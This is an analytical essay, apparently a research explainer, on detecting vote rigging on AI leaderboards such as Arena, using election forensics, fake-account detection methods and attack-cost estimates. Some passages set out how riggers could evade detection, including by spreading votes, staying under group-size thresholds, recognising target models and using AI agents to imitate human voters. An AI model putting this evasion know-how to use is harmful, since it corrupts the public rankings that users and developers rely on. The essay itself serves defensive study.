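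Rare languages pose the same problem. In January 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, while no other language reached 2%. A language with 1% of the votes would have had about 2,400 votes spread over 1,225 possible pairs of models, or about two per pair. With only two past votes, the LMSYS formula can't give a p-value below one in three. An operator can estimate a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each language, which shares information between pairs, but the scores will be imprecise for a language with few votes.

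A test that treats the majority as normal could flag voters who differ from the rest because they check answers more carefully. LMSYS asked graduate students to judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, using a search engine to check facts and spending three to five minutes on each battle. The students agreed with ordinary users 73% to 83% of the time, and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. LMSYS attributes most of this gap to ordinary users who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

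Past votes may also become a poor baseline as the public changes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that voters' standards have risen and notes that users can vote that both answers are bad. If people now vote this way more often, a test based on old votes could flag typical new users as abnormal. An operator can reduce the problem by comparing users only with others who voted in the same months.

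### What happens when an operator deletes their votes

Excluding honest voters with minority preferences is unfair to them and also changes the ranking. Suppose a model wins half of its battles, but 2% of the votes come from people who choose it only 20% of the time. If the operator removes that group, the model's win rate rises to 50.6% and its score rises by about 4 points. Near the top of the leaderboard, this is enough to move the model up a place, even though neither the model nor anyone's opinion has changed.

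Deleting flagged votes from the history used for testing can also make the next user with similar tastes look even more unusual. To avoid this, an operator could keep those votes in the history but leave them out of the ranking. It could also publish the ranking with and without them, so that readers can see how much the filter changes the results.

Another option is to collect better information about each vote. Huang and colleagues suggested letting users say how confident they are in their choice, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. This could help with honest mistakes, but a rigger could claim to be certain.

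### What Arena is known to use

Zhao and colleagues listed the LMSYS test among Arena's quality controls in 2024. In January 2025, Arena was also adding reCAPTCHA, which is meant to tell people from programs, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Arena's developers worked on that study, and one of them suggested exploring tests tailored to the site, but the paper doesn't show that Arena adopted the likelihood test.

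Arena added a filter for anomalous voters in September 2025, but doesn't name the test behind it in its April 2026 policy or the October version. The test could be the 2024 method, a likelihood test or something else. Its error rates might differ greatly from those in LMSYS's small trial, because Arena can combine voting patterns with logins, network addresses and vote times.

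## What election forensics can find in vote totals

Ballots are secret, so researchers who suspect election fraud look for unusual patterns in the published counts. Outsiders are in a similar position on Arena when they have vote totals but no account histories. Each of the main election tests is designed to detect a particular kind of fraud, so its usefulness on an arena depends on whether vote rigging there would produce the same patterns.

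### Turnout and vote share

Ballot stuffing, or adding false ballots to the box, raises both turnout and the favoured candidate's share of the vote. Suppose 500 of a polling station's 1,000 registered voters cast a ballot, and half of them choose candidate A. If an official adds 200 ballots for A, turnout rises from 50% to 70% and A's share rises from 50% to 64%.

*It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues, 2012) plotted turnout against the winner's share for small districts in 11 countries. In most countries the districts formed a single cluster. In Russia and Uganda the cluster stretched towards high turnout and a high winner's share, and there was a second cluster near 100% on both. In Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, the second cluster included roughly 3,000 districts where every vote went to the ruling party.

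The researchers simulated elections to estimate the extent of the fraud. They drew an honest turnout and vote share for each district from bell curves fitted to the main cluster. They then added moderate fraud to a fraction of districts, by counting some non-voters and opposing votes as votes for the winner, and extreme fraud to another fraction, by counting nearly all of them that way. The simulation that best matched Russia's 2011 results had moderate fraud in 64% of districts and extreme fraud in 3.3%, while the best match for Switzerland had no fraud.

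The 64% estimate for moderate fraud is less secure than the 3.3% estimate for extreme fraud, because districts without fraud can also differ in ways that a single bell curve doesn't capture. Canada had two clusters because French-speaking and English-speaking areas voted differently, and Finland's cluster was spread out after a controversial party drew more people to the polls. Klimek and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can affect the estimate of moderate fraud, but argue that they can't explain thousands of districts near 100%. *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) concluded that irregularities had decided that vote, but it found no sign of extreme fraud, so its conclusion depends on subtler patterns.

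An arena has no register of voters, so it has no turnout in the usual sense. The closest equivalent is the share of a model's battles that end in a vote. Suppose an arena with 100 models shows each one in 1,000 battles a day, and users vote in 400 of them. One model wins 240 of its 400 votes. A rigger then opens 2,500 more battles, meets that model in 50 of them, votes for it every time and abstains otherwise. The share of the model's battles that end in a vote rises from 40% to 43%, and its win rate rises from 60% to 64%. For the other models, the share that end in a vote falls to 38%.

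An honest model could show a similar pattern if its striking answers led more people to vote. But that effect should be present every day, so a sudden change would be more suspicious than a steady difference. Only the operator can run this test, because public releases leave out battles without a vote. A rigger could also defeat it by voting in every battle.

### Round percentages

Officials who have to report an impressive turnout may aim for a round figure. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, counted the Russian polling stations where turnout or the leader's share was within 0.05 points of a whole percentage. By chance, each figure should be that close about one time in ten, so about 19% of stations (1 − 0.9²) should have at least one such figure. The exact share depends on station sizes, so the researchers simulated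 each election 10,000 times without falsification.

In 2000 and 2003 the real numbers fell within the simulated range. From 2004 to 2012 they exceeded every simulation, typically by about 1,000 of the country's roughly 95,000 stations and by almost 2,000 in 2008. Tired officials rounding their counts can't explain this, because the official forms recorded ballots and not percentages. In a station with 974 registered voters, 70% turnout takes 682 ballots, which isn't a round number. The researchers also found no excess of half percentages, such as 70.5%.

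A vote rigger on Arena is more likely to target a rival's score than a win rate of exactly 60%, which they have no reason to aim for. An investigator could therefore look for models that narrowly overtake a rival just before a prediction market settles. But monthly contracts settle only 12 times a year, and narrow leads are common even without rigging when neighbouring models are about 3 points apart.

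### Last digits

The last digit of a vote count rarely affects who wins. In a fair election, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear last about 10% of the time, as long as the counts vary by more than about ten votes and few are very small. People who invent numbers rarely produce this pattern. *What the Numbers Say* (Beber and Scacco, 2012) cites an experiment in which 458 students each wrote down 25 random digits. About 70% never wrote the same digit twice in a row, which would happen by chance only 8% of the time.

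Beber and Scacco found nothing unusual in the last digits of vote counts from the 5,976 wards in Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election. In handwritten results from Plateau state in Nigeria's 2003 presidential election, they found too many counts ending in zero. Chance would produce last digits this uneven about 1% of the time for the ruling party's votes, and less than 0.01% of the time for the main opposition party's votes and for the total votes.

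An uneven distribution of last digits in vote totals is good evidence that officials made up or rounded numbers, but the test can't detect ballot stuffing, because an accurate count of false ballots has an ordinary last digit. It would also miss totals that an official made up with a random number generator.

### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, such as city populations, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d as

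log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

This is 30.1% for 1 and only 4.6% for 9. The law fits the first digits of vote counts badly, because they depend heavily on the size of the districts. Election researchers have therefore concentrated on the second digit, which has a probability of

log₁₀(1 + 1/(10 + d)) + log₁₀(1 + 1/(20 + d)) + … + log₁₀(1 + 1/(90 + d)).

Under Benford's law, second-digit probabilities fall from 12.0% for 0 to 8.5% for 9, and the mean second digit is 4.187. The usual test is whether the mean in the actual vote counts differs significantly from 4.187.

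Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, tested this method on simulated elections with districts of varying size. It flagged 34% of the results from fair elections. When they transferred an average of 15% of the loser's votes to the winner, it flagged 40%, so it was barely more likely to flag a fraudulent result than a fair one.

The test also did poorly on real fraud. In Ukraine's 2007 parliamentary election, officials in Donetsk moved at least 100,000 votes from one party to the Socialists. Those votes made up around 80% of the Socialists' total there, yet the Socialists' mean second digit was 4.08, close to the expected value. The other party lost only 5% to 10% of its votes, but its mean was 3.66, which looked much more suspicious.

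Mebane's (2011) reply, *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, agreed that a mean other than 4.187 is not in itself evidence of fraud. Presidential votes in Los Angeles had deviated from it in 2000 and 2004, and nobody reasonable suspected massive fraud there. But the reply dismissed the simulations because they used normal distributions, whose second digits generally don't follow Benford's law. It also objected that some of the Ukrainian data were for whole counties, whereas the test was meant for precincts. That objection doesn't apply to the Donetsk result, which came from precincts.

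Mebane suggested that the expected digits depend on the contest, for instance on whether voters abandon a weak candidate. He left open whether a test that accounted for this could detect fraud. A few years later, Kobak and colleagues described the Benford evidence on Russian elections as inconclusive.

### Why digit tests suit arenas badly

Digit tests work, if at all, because people enter false totals by hand. On Arena, a computer counts the votes. If a rigger adds 700 wins to a model that has 4,312, the new total is 5,012, and neither number has unusual digits.

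There is no reason to expect Arena scores to follow Benford's law either. In late November 2026, the top three text models all had scores starting with 15 because of the scale Arena uses.

Developers type in the benchmark results they announce, but honest results can have very uneven last digits. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, every possible single-run score from 85.4% to 94.9% ends in 4 or 9. A last-digit test would flag a table of such scores as clearly fabricated. Even on a benchmark with evenly spread digits, an investigator would need about 300 scores to have an 80% chance of detecting that 15% of them ended in zero instead of the expected 10%.

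### Adding 700 rigged wins to 20,000 votes

The order of the votes is more useful than the digits of the totals. *Statistical study of the transcript of vote counts in multi-member constituencies* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2025) uses transcripts of counting in municipal elections to detect ballot stuffing. Ballots stuffed in a bundle may stay together and produce a long run for one candidate. On an arena, vote timestamps could reveal a similar run.

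To test a group of votes on one model, an investigator can compare its wins with the number that the Bradley-Terry model predicts:

z = (actual wins − sum of p) / √(sum of p(1 − p)).

Here p is the model's predicted chance of winning each battle, so the test accounts for each opponent's strength. The predictions have to come from other votes, because scores fitted to the same votes would always make predicted and actual wins equal.

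Suppose a model wins 60% of 20,000 honest votes, and a rigger adds 700 wins. The model now has 12,700 wins in 20,700 votes, which raises its win rate to 61.4%, an increase of about 1.35 percentage points, or 10 Arena points. The standard error is 0.34 percentage points, so the increase is nearly four standard errors. Chance alone would produce an increase that large about once in 30,000 tries.

The rigging is even easier to see if it happens quickly. If the honest votes arrive evenly over 20 weeks, the result depends on how the rigger spreads the 700 wins:

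| Period of rigging | Honest votes in that period | Win rate in that period | Standard errors above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,000 | 76.5% | 13.9 |
| Four weeks | 4,000 | 66.0% | 8.3 |
| 20 weeks | 20,000 | 61.4% | 4.0 |

A gambler who must change the ranking before a deadline may have to accept this risk, while a developer can spread the votes over months.

These figures assume the investigator knows the honest win rate is exactly 60%. If that rate was estimated from an earlier sample of 20,000 votes, it has its own error, and the increase over 20 weeks shrinks to 2.8 standard errors.

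Real votes also vary more than coin tosses. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's votes had 1.71 times the expected variance in a log that ends in August 2024 and 1.13 times in a 2025 release. Correcting for the larger figure reduces 2.8 standard errors to 2.1. Extra variation made Kobak and colleagues' test more conservative because it blurs any excess of round percentages, but here it causes false alarms.

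An investigator who checked 300 models every week would run 15,600 tests a year. Even if all the votes were honest and varied no more than coin tosses, about 21 of the results would exceed three standard errors.

### How much honest votes drift

The main published analysis of Arena votes over time, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, covers 1,260,967 votes on fixed versions of models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of users who voted that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. But the 95% interval for its total change over those seven months was ±1.9 points, so the data can't rule out a drift larger than the effect of the 700 rigged wins. In 2023, when there were fewer votes, that share fell by as much as 9.4 points.

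Sudden changes also occur without any sign of rigging. On 7 August 2024, Arena's traffic rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 battles a day, just as a new OpenAI model took the top rating. The share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 8.7 points. If those votes count as ties and replace votes for a winner, a model with a 40% win rate rises to about 41.4%, even though nobody has started to prefer it. The 700 rigged wins produced an increase of the same size.

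Promotion could have a similar effect by bringing in users with different tastes or questions. Singh and colleagues found that mathematics, coding and longer conversations became more common on Arena over time. Suppose a model wins 70% of its coding battles and 55% of the rest. If coding grows from a third of its battles to 42%, its overall win rate rises from 60% to 61.3%.

### Using other models as a control group

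Changes in the voting public should affect many models, whereas rigging usually favours one, so an investigator can subtract the average change among similar models from the suspected model's change. If the suspected model gains 1.35 points and similar models gain 1 point on average, only 0.35 points remain, about one standard error.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tried this kind of correction on "both are bad" votes. For each of 18 unchanged models, it estimated the monthly drift from battles without that model and subtracted it from the model's trend. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Four models still had a statistically significant trend, although chance would produce only about one. The method removes most of the shared drift, but some models also have trends of their own, and nobody appears to have tested how well it works for win rates.

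A model update is one such reason. Of the 129 models in the data, 23 had names that could refer to a changing model, so a sudden improvement in one of them could be genuine. Even a fixed version can behave differently if its host changes the system prompt or the limit on answer length. Of 40 supposedly fixed models, only eight passed the study's strict test for stable answer length.

Model launches also complicate the analysis. A burst of votes on a new model is normal, and Bakshi and colleagues note that many of the model's early battles are against its predecessor. Its raw win rate may therefore change as it meets other opponents.

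### Comparing groups of battles

Investigators can treat a group of battles, such as those from one country, like a polling station. If all 700 rigged wins came from a country that cast only 300 honest votes on the model, the model's win rate there would be 88%, compared with 60% elsewhere. Investigators could make the same comparison across languages, subjects or opponents.

However, honest groups also differ, and strategic prompting can exploit those differences without any false votes. Comparing changes within groups helps. A rise in a model's win rate in Korean battles from 55% to 70% in one week would be suspicious unless the model had changed, but a constant 70% would not be.

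Differences between opponents can be just as misleading. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same model are more one-sided than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, probably because voters focus on the few details that differ. Votes between different sizes of a model show a similar effect. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes that picked a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The difference is about eight standard errors if the prediction is exact. A test that treated each pair of models as a polling station would flag this pair, even though the likely cause is that the two models write alike.

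### Data that would make these tests possible

Outsiders could already run several of these tests on old votes. The log that ends in August 2024 has nearly 1.8 million battles, each with the time, the language and a coded identifier for the voter's network address. It also has labels for code, mathematics and difficulty, but not the conversations. Two smaller releases include the answers. One has 106,134 votes from June to August 2024, and the other has 135,634 from April to July 2025. No published study appears to have searched these data for bursts of rigged votes.

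Small samples are a serious limitation for the current ranking. If Arena released a random 10% of the votes in the example, the sample would include about 70 of the 700 rigged wins, and the increase would fall from 4.0 standard errors to 1.3.

Arena could publish daily totals for each model without releasing any conversations. The most useful figures would be the model's battles, votes, actual wins and predicted wins, separated by language and subject, and the number of votes the filters removed. Investigators would also need the sampling probabilities and the dates of any known model updates. Daily totals for each pair of models would be less practical, because 300 models form 44,850 pairs, most of which would get few or no votes. If Arena published the totals a month late, riggers couldn't use them to check each day whether their votes had counted.

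## Finding fake accounts that act together

A rigger can evade tests of individual voters by spreading votes over many accounts, so the operator has to work out which accounts act together. It is hard to make each voter prove that they are a separate person.

### Why proof of identity needs an authority

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined whether members of a computer network can verify, without a trusted authority, that two strangers are different parties. They could give each stranger a task that uses up resources, such as a puzzle that takes a computer one minute. But someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 strangers. If the tests happen at different times, one party can pass as any number of strangers, because the same computer can take one test after another.

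The members could instead accept anyone whom enough existing members vouch for. This fails once a rigger has that many false identities in the network, because those identities can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that one party can always pose as many unless everybody has nearly equal resources and all the tests happen at once. These conditions are unrealistic in a large network.

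CAPTCHA puzzles have the same weakness as tests at different times. One person can solve them for a hundred accounts in turn.

An arena has a central operator, but a login usually proves only that somebody controls an email address or a phone number. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification depends on an authority that gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no way to ensure this. Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a site that treats each IP address as one user, as LMSYS's test of single voters did, depends on how internet providers assign addresses. Douceur warned that a proposed privacy feature for IP addresses would undermine such systems.

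### Friendships as evidence

Operators who can't verify identities directly can look for signs that accounts are fake. One family of methods uses friendships on social networks. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposed this as a defence against a user who outvotes honest people with false identities. The methods assume that an attacker can create any number of fake accounts and link them to one another, but can persuade few real people to befriend the fake accounts.

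SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, developed, starts with a few accounts that the operator knows are real. It gives them a fixed amount of "trust", which then spreads in steps. In each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends, so the new trust of account v is

T(v) = sum of T(u) / (number of u's friends), over all friends u of v.

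The program stops early, after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result, with the most suspicious at the bottom.

Suppose a network has 1,000 real users and 100 fakes, each with ten friends, but only five friendships connect the two groups. About 0.05% of the real users' trust passes to the fakes in each step. After ten steps the fakes have about 0.5% of the trust but 9% of the friendships, so their trust per friendship is about a twentieth of the real users'. If half of each fake's friends were real, the trust would spread almost evenly within ten steps, and ranking accounts by trust per friendship would not separate the fakes from the real users.

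At Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious were fake, compared with only about 5% of the accounts that users reported. But *Íntegro* points out that attackers can befriend many real users with simple tricks, which breaks SybilRank's main assumption. The Íntegro system also predicts which real users are likely to fall for these tricks. According to Boshmaf (2016), its precision at Tuenti was up to ten times that of SybilRank.

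Arenas have no friendships between voters. An operator could link accounts that share a network address, but such a link suggests that the accounts may have the same owner, whereas a friendship with a real person is evidence that an account is genuine. An account with no links would be suspicious on a social network but normal on an arena. An arena could use a social network's evidence by requiring voters to log in through it, but the company running the network would have to disclose which accounts it distrusted.

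### Accounts that do the same things at the same times

Other methods look for groups of accounts that repeatedly act together. Fake accounts cost money to create and maintain, so their owners reuse them. Customers who buy likes or followers usually want them by a deadline. Both the reuse and the deadlines produce synchronised activity.

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that Facebook used to find fake likes. It searches for groups of at least n accounts that have liked the same m pages, with the likes for each page falling within a short period. The period can differ from page to page, so someone selling likes can't avoid detection by waiting a few months between customers. A looser version also catches accounts that liked only most of the m pages within those periods.

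Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups and found that all of them had produced likes by deceit, though this result is still compatible with up to 15% of all groups being innocent. Only five of the 22 groups consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and the rest from other malware, stolen passwords or tricks played on users.

CopyCatch would miss the simplest attack on an arena, which is to promote a single model, because it looks for accounts that act together on several targets. Suppose it looks for 20 accounts that have liked the same five pages, with their likes on each page falling within a week. Someone with 1,000 accounts could use all of them at once on four pages without detection, and would have to slow down only from the fifth.

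Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, developed a more flexible program, SynchroTrap, which also handles actions that a user can repeat. It works in four steps:

1. Record each action as a user, a time and a shared object, such as a network address or the page that the user liked.
2. Match two users' actions if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
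3. Calculate each pair's similarity over a longer period, such as a week, by dividing the number of matched actions by the number of distinct actions. If two users each act 20 times and 15 of the actions match, their similarity is 15/(20 + 20 − 15), or 0.6.
4. Link every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat all accounts connected by a chain of links as one group.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and judged at least 99% of the accounts malicious in each of the five activities it covered. Other defences had missed more than 70% of the accounts in the three activities where a comparison was possible. The sample checks are good evidence that SynchroTrap rarely flagged innocent users, but they can't show how many campaigns it missed.

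Facebook achieved this accuracy partly by ignoring groups of fewer than 200 accounts, so someone rigging a leaderboard with 100 accounts would escape detection. The final step can also group unrelated people together, since A may resemble B and B may resemble C even if A and C have nothing in common. A lower size threshold would make these mistaken groups more likely to be flagged.

A patient rigger can also spread actions over time. Cao, Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one object without detection, but with one-hour windows over a week the limit is about 10^49 accounts. In practice, the expense and delay of spreading out an attack provide the protection. SynchroTrap also needs a sustained pattern and doesn't work in real time, so a gambler who casts all the false votes just before a bet settles might be paid before the operator finds the group.

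Density methods look for groups of accounts and targets with unusually many links between them, and ignore timing. For example, if 100 accounts have all liked the same 20 obscure pages, the accounts and pages form a group of 120 members with 2,000 links, or about 17 per member. One approach repeatedly removes the account or page with the fewest links and keeps the densest group found along the way. It can give less weight to links to popular pages, so that fake accounts can't hide by liking those pages too.

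On an arena, accounts that vote on many of the same models would be weak evidence of coordination, because the site chooses which models each user sees. Accounts that submit many of the same unusual prompts would be stronger evidence, because users write their own prompts.

### Fake stars on GitHub

Researchers have used these ideas to study GitHub stars, a popularity measure that matters to AI developers. GitHub is a site where programmers share code. Its users can "star" a project, and some investors treat stars as a sign of success. Sellers offer fake stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) built a program called StarScout and applied it to 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024.

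StarScout looks for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single project, takes at most one other action there on the same day, and is never active again. The other, which comes from CopyCatch, is a group of at least 50 accounts and ten projects in which at least 25 of the accounts star each project within 30 days.

Searching for the two patterns turned up 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 projects. But fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal, so having fake stars doesn't mean a project bought them. He et al. therefore kept only projects where suspected fakes were more than 10% of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up most of the new stars. This left 18,617 projects, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

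No list of genuine and fake stars exists to check these results against, so the researchers counted how many of the projects and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025:

| | Before the extra filter | After the extra filter | Random comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects deleted | 70.05% | 90.42% | 5.03% |
| Accounts deleted | 18.77% | 57.07% | 3.54% |

The difference is too large to be chance. The filter clearly helped, raising the deletion rate from 14% to 79% for projects that StarScout identified only from accounts with little activity. But deletion is indirect evidence of fake stars. Many of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and GitHub might have removed them for spreading malware or infringing copyright even if every star had been real.

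He and colleagues also tested StarScout on a known malware campaign. StarScout found 688 of the campaign's 847 projects (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). It might find a smaller share of the stars bought by an ordinary start-up, because some sellers use real people or realistic accounts. He and colleagues note that sellers of Facebook likes have evaded similar methods by avoiding bursts and imitating normal users.

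Of 299 randomly chosen projects that were still online, 45 (15%) concerned AI and 93 (31%) were spam or attempts to trick users. This sample excluded projects that had reached GitHub's trending page or were linked to published software packages. Of the 78 suspected projects that had reached the trending page, 25 concerned AI. Many of the AI projects accompanied academic papers or came from start-ups.

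The researchers did not name individual projects unless they were obviously malicious. Even if StarScout were right about 99% of projects, about 180 of the accusations would be false. The researchers say that StarScout's evidence alone is not enough to punish anyone, and that confirming it would usually require private records such as network addresses. A similar analysis of arena votes would need the same caution.

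### Pooling the votes of a group

Once an operator has found a group, it can test whether the members favour a model. Suppose honest users choose model X in 55% of its battles, and 100 accounts each see X ten times and choose it every time. It is hard to show that any one of these accounts is dishonest, because about 2,500 in a million honest users would do the same by chance. But the group gives X 1,000 wins, when about 550 are expected. The standard error is √(1,000 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 16 wins, so the excess of 450 wins is nearly 29 standard errors.

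Pooling also exposes a more careful rigger. An account that chooses X in seven of its ten votes looks ordinary, since 27% of honest users would choose X at least that often. But 100 such accounts give X 700 wins in 1,000 votes, which is 9.5 standard errors above the number expected from honest users.

This calculation is valid only if the operator found the group without using the votes it then tests. If the operator searches a million honest users for those who chose X ten times out of ten, it will find about 2,500, and any 100 of them will together have chosen X in all 1,000 of their battles. That looks like overwhelming evidence of rigging, but it happens because the operator selected users who had always chosen X.

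One solution is to choose the accounts by their earlier votes and test only their later ones. Accounts that favoured X by luck should return to choosing it about 55% of the time. But this doesn't rule out genuine taste, because people who prefer X's style will keep choosing it.

Shared tastes are a problem even if the operator groups accounts by other evidence. People who share a network address may work for the same company or speak the same language. Suppose honest groups differ in how often they choose X, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The evidence then becomes much weaker:

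| Group | Wins for X | Standard errors above expectation if all honest groups are alike | The same if honest groups differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accounts that always choose X | 1,000 of 1,000 | 28.6 | 8.6 |
| 100 accounts that choose X 70% of the time | 700 of 1,000 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 accounts that always choose X, mixed with 900 honest accounts | 5,950 of 10,000 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

The last row shows why accurate grouping matters. If the riggers share a popular network service with many honest users, the test may miss them even though they vote for X every time. An operator that tests 10,000 groups must raise the cut-off from the usual 1.6 standard errors to about 4.4 to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%.

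The operator should also pool the accounts' votes in battles without X. In a pool of 100 evenly sampled models, the 100 accounts would have to open about 50,000 battles to see X 1,000 times. If they voted for the weaker model in the rest, a strategy that Fleisig and colleagues tested, they would cast about 49,000 such votes. Honest users who chose the weaker model 40% of the time would cast only about 19,600. If the riggers abstained instead, each account would have hundreds of prompts and hardly any votes, which would also be unusual.

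### Grouping voters without looking at their votes

SynchroTrap's method suits this task because it can group accounts by when they act and which network addresses they use. It works without data on which model they voted for, so an operator could reserve the votes for the pooled test. The public Arena log that ends in August 2024 has enough data for a limited trial.

IP addresses alone would be a poor guide to which accounts act together. The two million accounts that SynchroTrap caught had used about 1.2 million addresses, some of them from cloud companies and shared connections. Honest people share addresses too, and on one day a few addresses each had more than 100,000 active Facebook users. An operator would learn more by looking for accounts that moved between the same addresses at the same times.

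Shared prompts are another clue that accounts may be acting together. The attack in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* uses programs that recognise the target model from its answer to a particular prompt. The attacker must train a separate program for each prompt, which is a reason to reuse prompts across accounts. If 100 accounts send the same long and unusual question, they may have the same owner.

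They may also be students with the same homework, or people trying a puzzle they saw online. Honest voters can favour one model on a particular prompt, so the operator should compare the group's votes with other users' votes on similar prompts. If X wins 80% of other users' battles on those prompts, a group that chooses it 80% of the time is not unusual.

### What an attack costs

An operator that can't identify every rigger can still make rigging expensive. The study gives a formula for an attack that needs N actions, which can be prompts or votes:

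cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of recognising the target.

Here m is the number of actions the site allows each account, and the brackets around N/m mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. The last term is a one-time cost of $440 for 200 prompts, at the study's estimate of about $2.20 each.

In the study's simulation, raising a model from second place to first took 45,000 prompts. The table below shows how defences would change the cost of that attack. The prices of $1 and $5 per account and 0.3 cents per CAPTCHA are hypothetical.

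| Defences | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $441 |
| 50 prompts per account, $1 accounts | 900 | $1,340 |
| 10 prompts per account, $1 accounts | 4,500 | $4,940 |
| The same, with a CAPTCHA for every prompt | 4,500 | $5,075 |
| The same, with logins that raise the price of an account to $5 | 4,500 | $23,075 |
| The same, with a new prompt required every time | 4,500 | $121,635 |

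At these prices, CAPTCHAs add only $135 to the cost of an attack. Logins and rate limits work better together, because a strict limit increases the number of accounts an attacker needs and a login makes each account more expensive. In Castle's example of a gambler who could add $50,000 to an expected payout by rigging a result, only the last set of defences would make the attack unprofitable.

The limit has to cover prompts as well as votes. The same attack needed only 696 votes, so if each account were limited to ten votes but had no limit on prompts, the attacker would need 70 accounts.

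Strict limits also affect honest users. The study suggests basing the limit on how much ordinary people use the site, for example by setting it at the median. That would restrict about half of users, who supply most of the votes. Logging in is little trouble for honest users who already have an email or social media account, but some may behave differently, or stay away, once they are no longer anonymous.

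Arena already had rate limits before the study. The version published in July 2025 still described logins and reCAPTCHA as being added.

### Stolen accounts, hired voters and AI agents

A rigger who can use other people's accounts doesn't have to buy new ones. When Facebook's staff examined accounts that SynchroTrap had detected installing malicious apps, they classified 42.9% as taken over through malware, 21.4% as taken over by tricking their owners, and 28.6% as fake. These percentages match six, three and four accounts out of 14, so the sample may have been very small. The result is still consistent with the CopyCatch investigation, in which most groups involved real people's accounts.

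A stolen account has a normal history and can pass a login check. Of the accounts SynchroTrap caught, 5% to 15% were caught twice, in some cases because the attacker or the real owner had passed Facebook's CAPTCHA or text-message check.

According to the study, stopping a well-funded attacker is almost impossible, because the attacker could pay many users to submit votes that look legitimate. Hired voters have their own devices, addresses and writing styles, so an operator would have little evidence linking them.

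AI agents could provide some of the same variety more cheaply. An agent can write a different natural-sounding prompt for each battle, pause as if reading and vote at irregular times. This would weaken tests for repeated prompts and synchronised activity, but the agent would still need accounts and network addresses.

Requiring new prompts may also hinder attackers less than the table suggests. Fleisig and colleagues identified models from their answers to ordinary Arena prompts, without training a program for each prompt. For models with downloadable weights, they calculated each candidate's probability of producing the exact answer and chose the highest, with more than 80% precision. For proprietary models, they compared the answer with one new answer from each candidate and were right only about 40% to 50% of the time.

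Disguising fake accounts better doesn't reduce the number of extra wins a rigger needs. If moving a model up takes 450 more wins than honest voters would have given it, those wins must appear in the data, whether they come from one account or a thousand. The disguise works by preventing the arena's operator from grouping the right accounts together.
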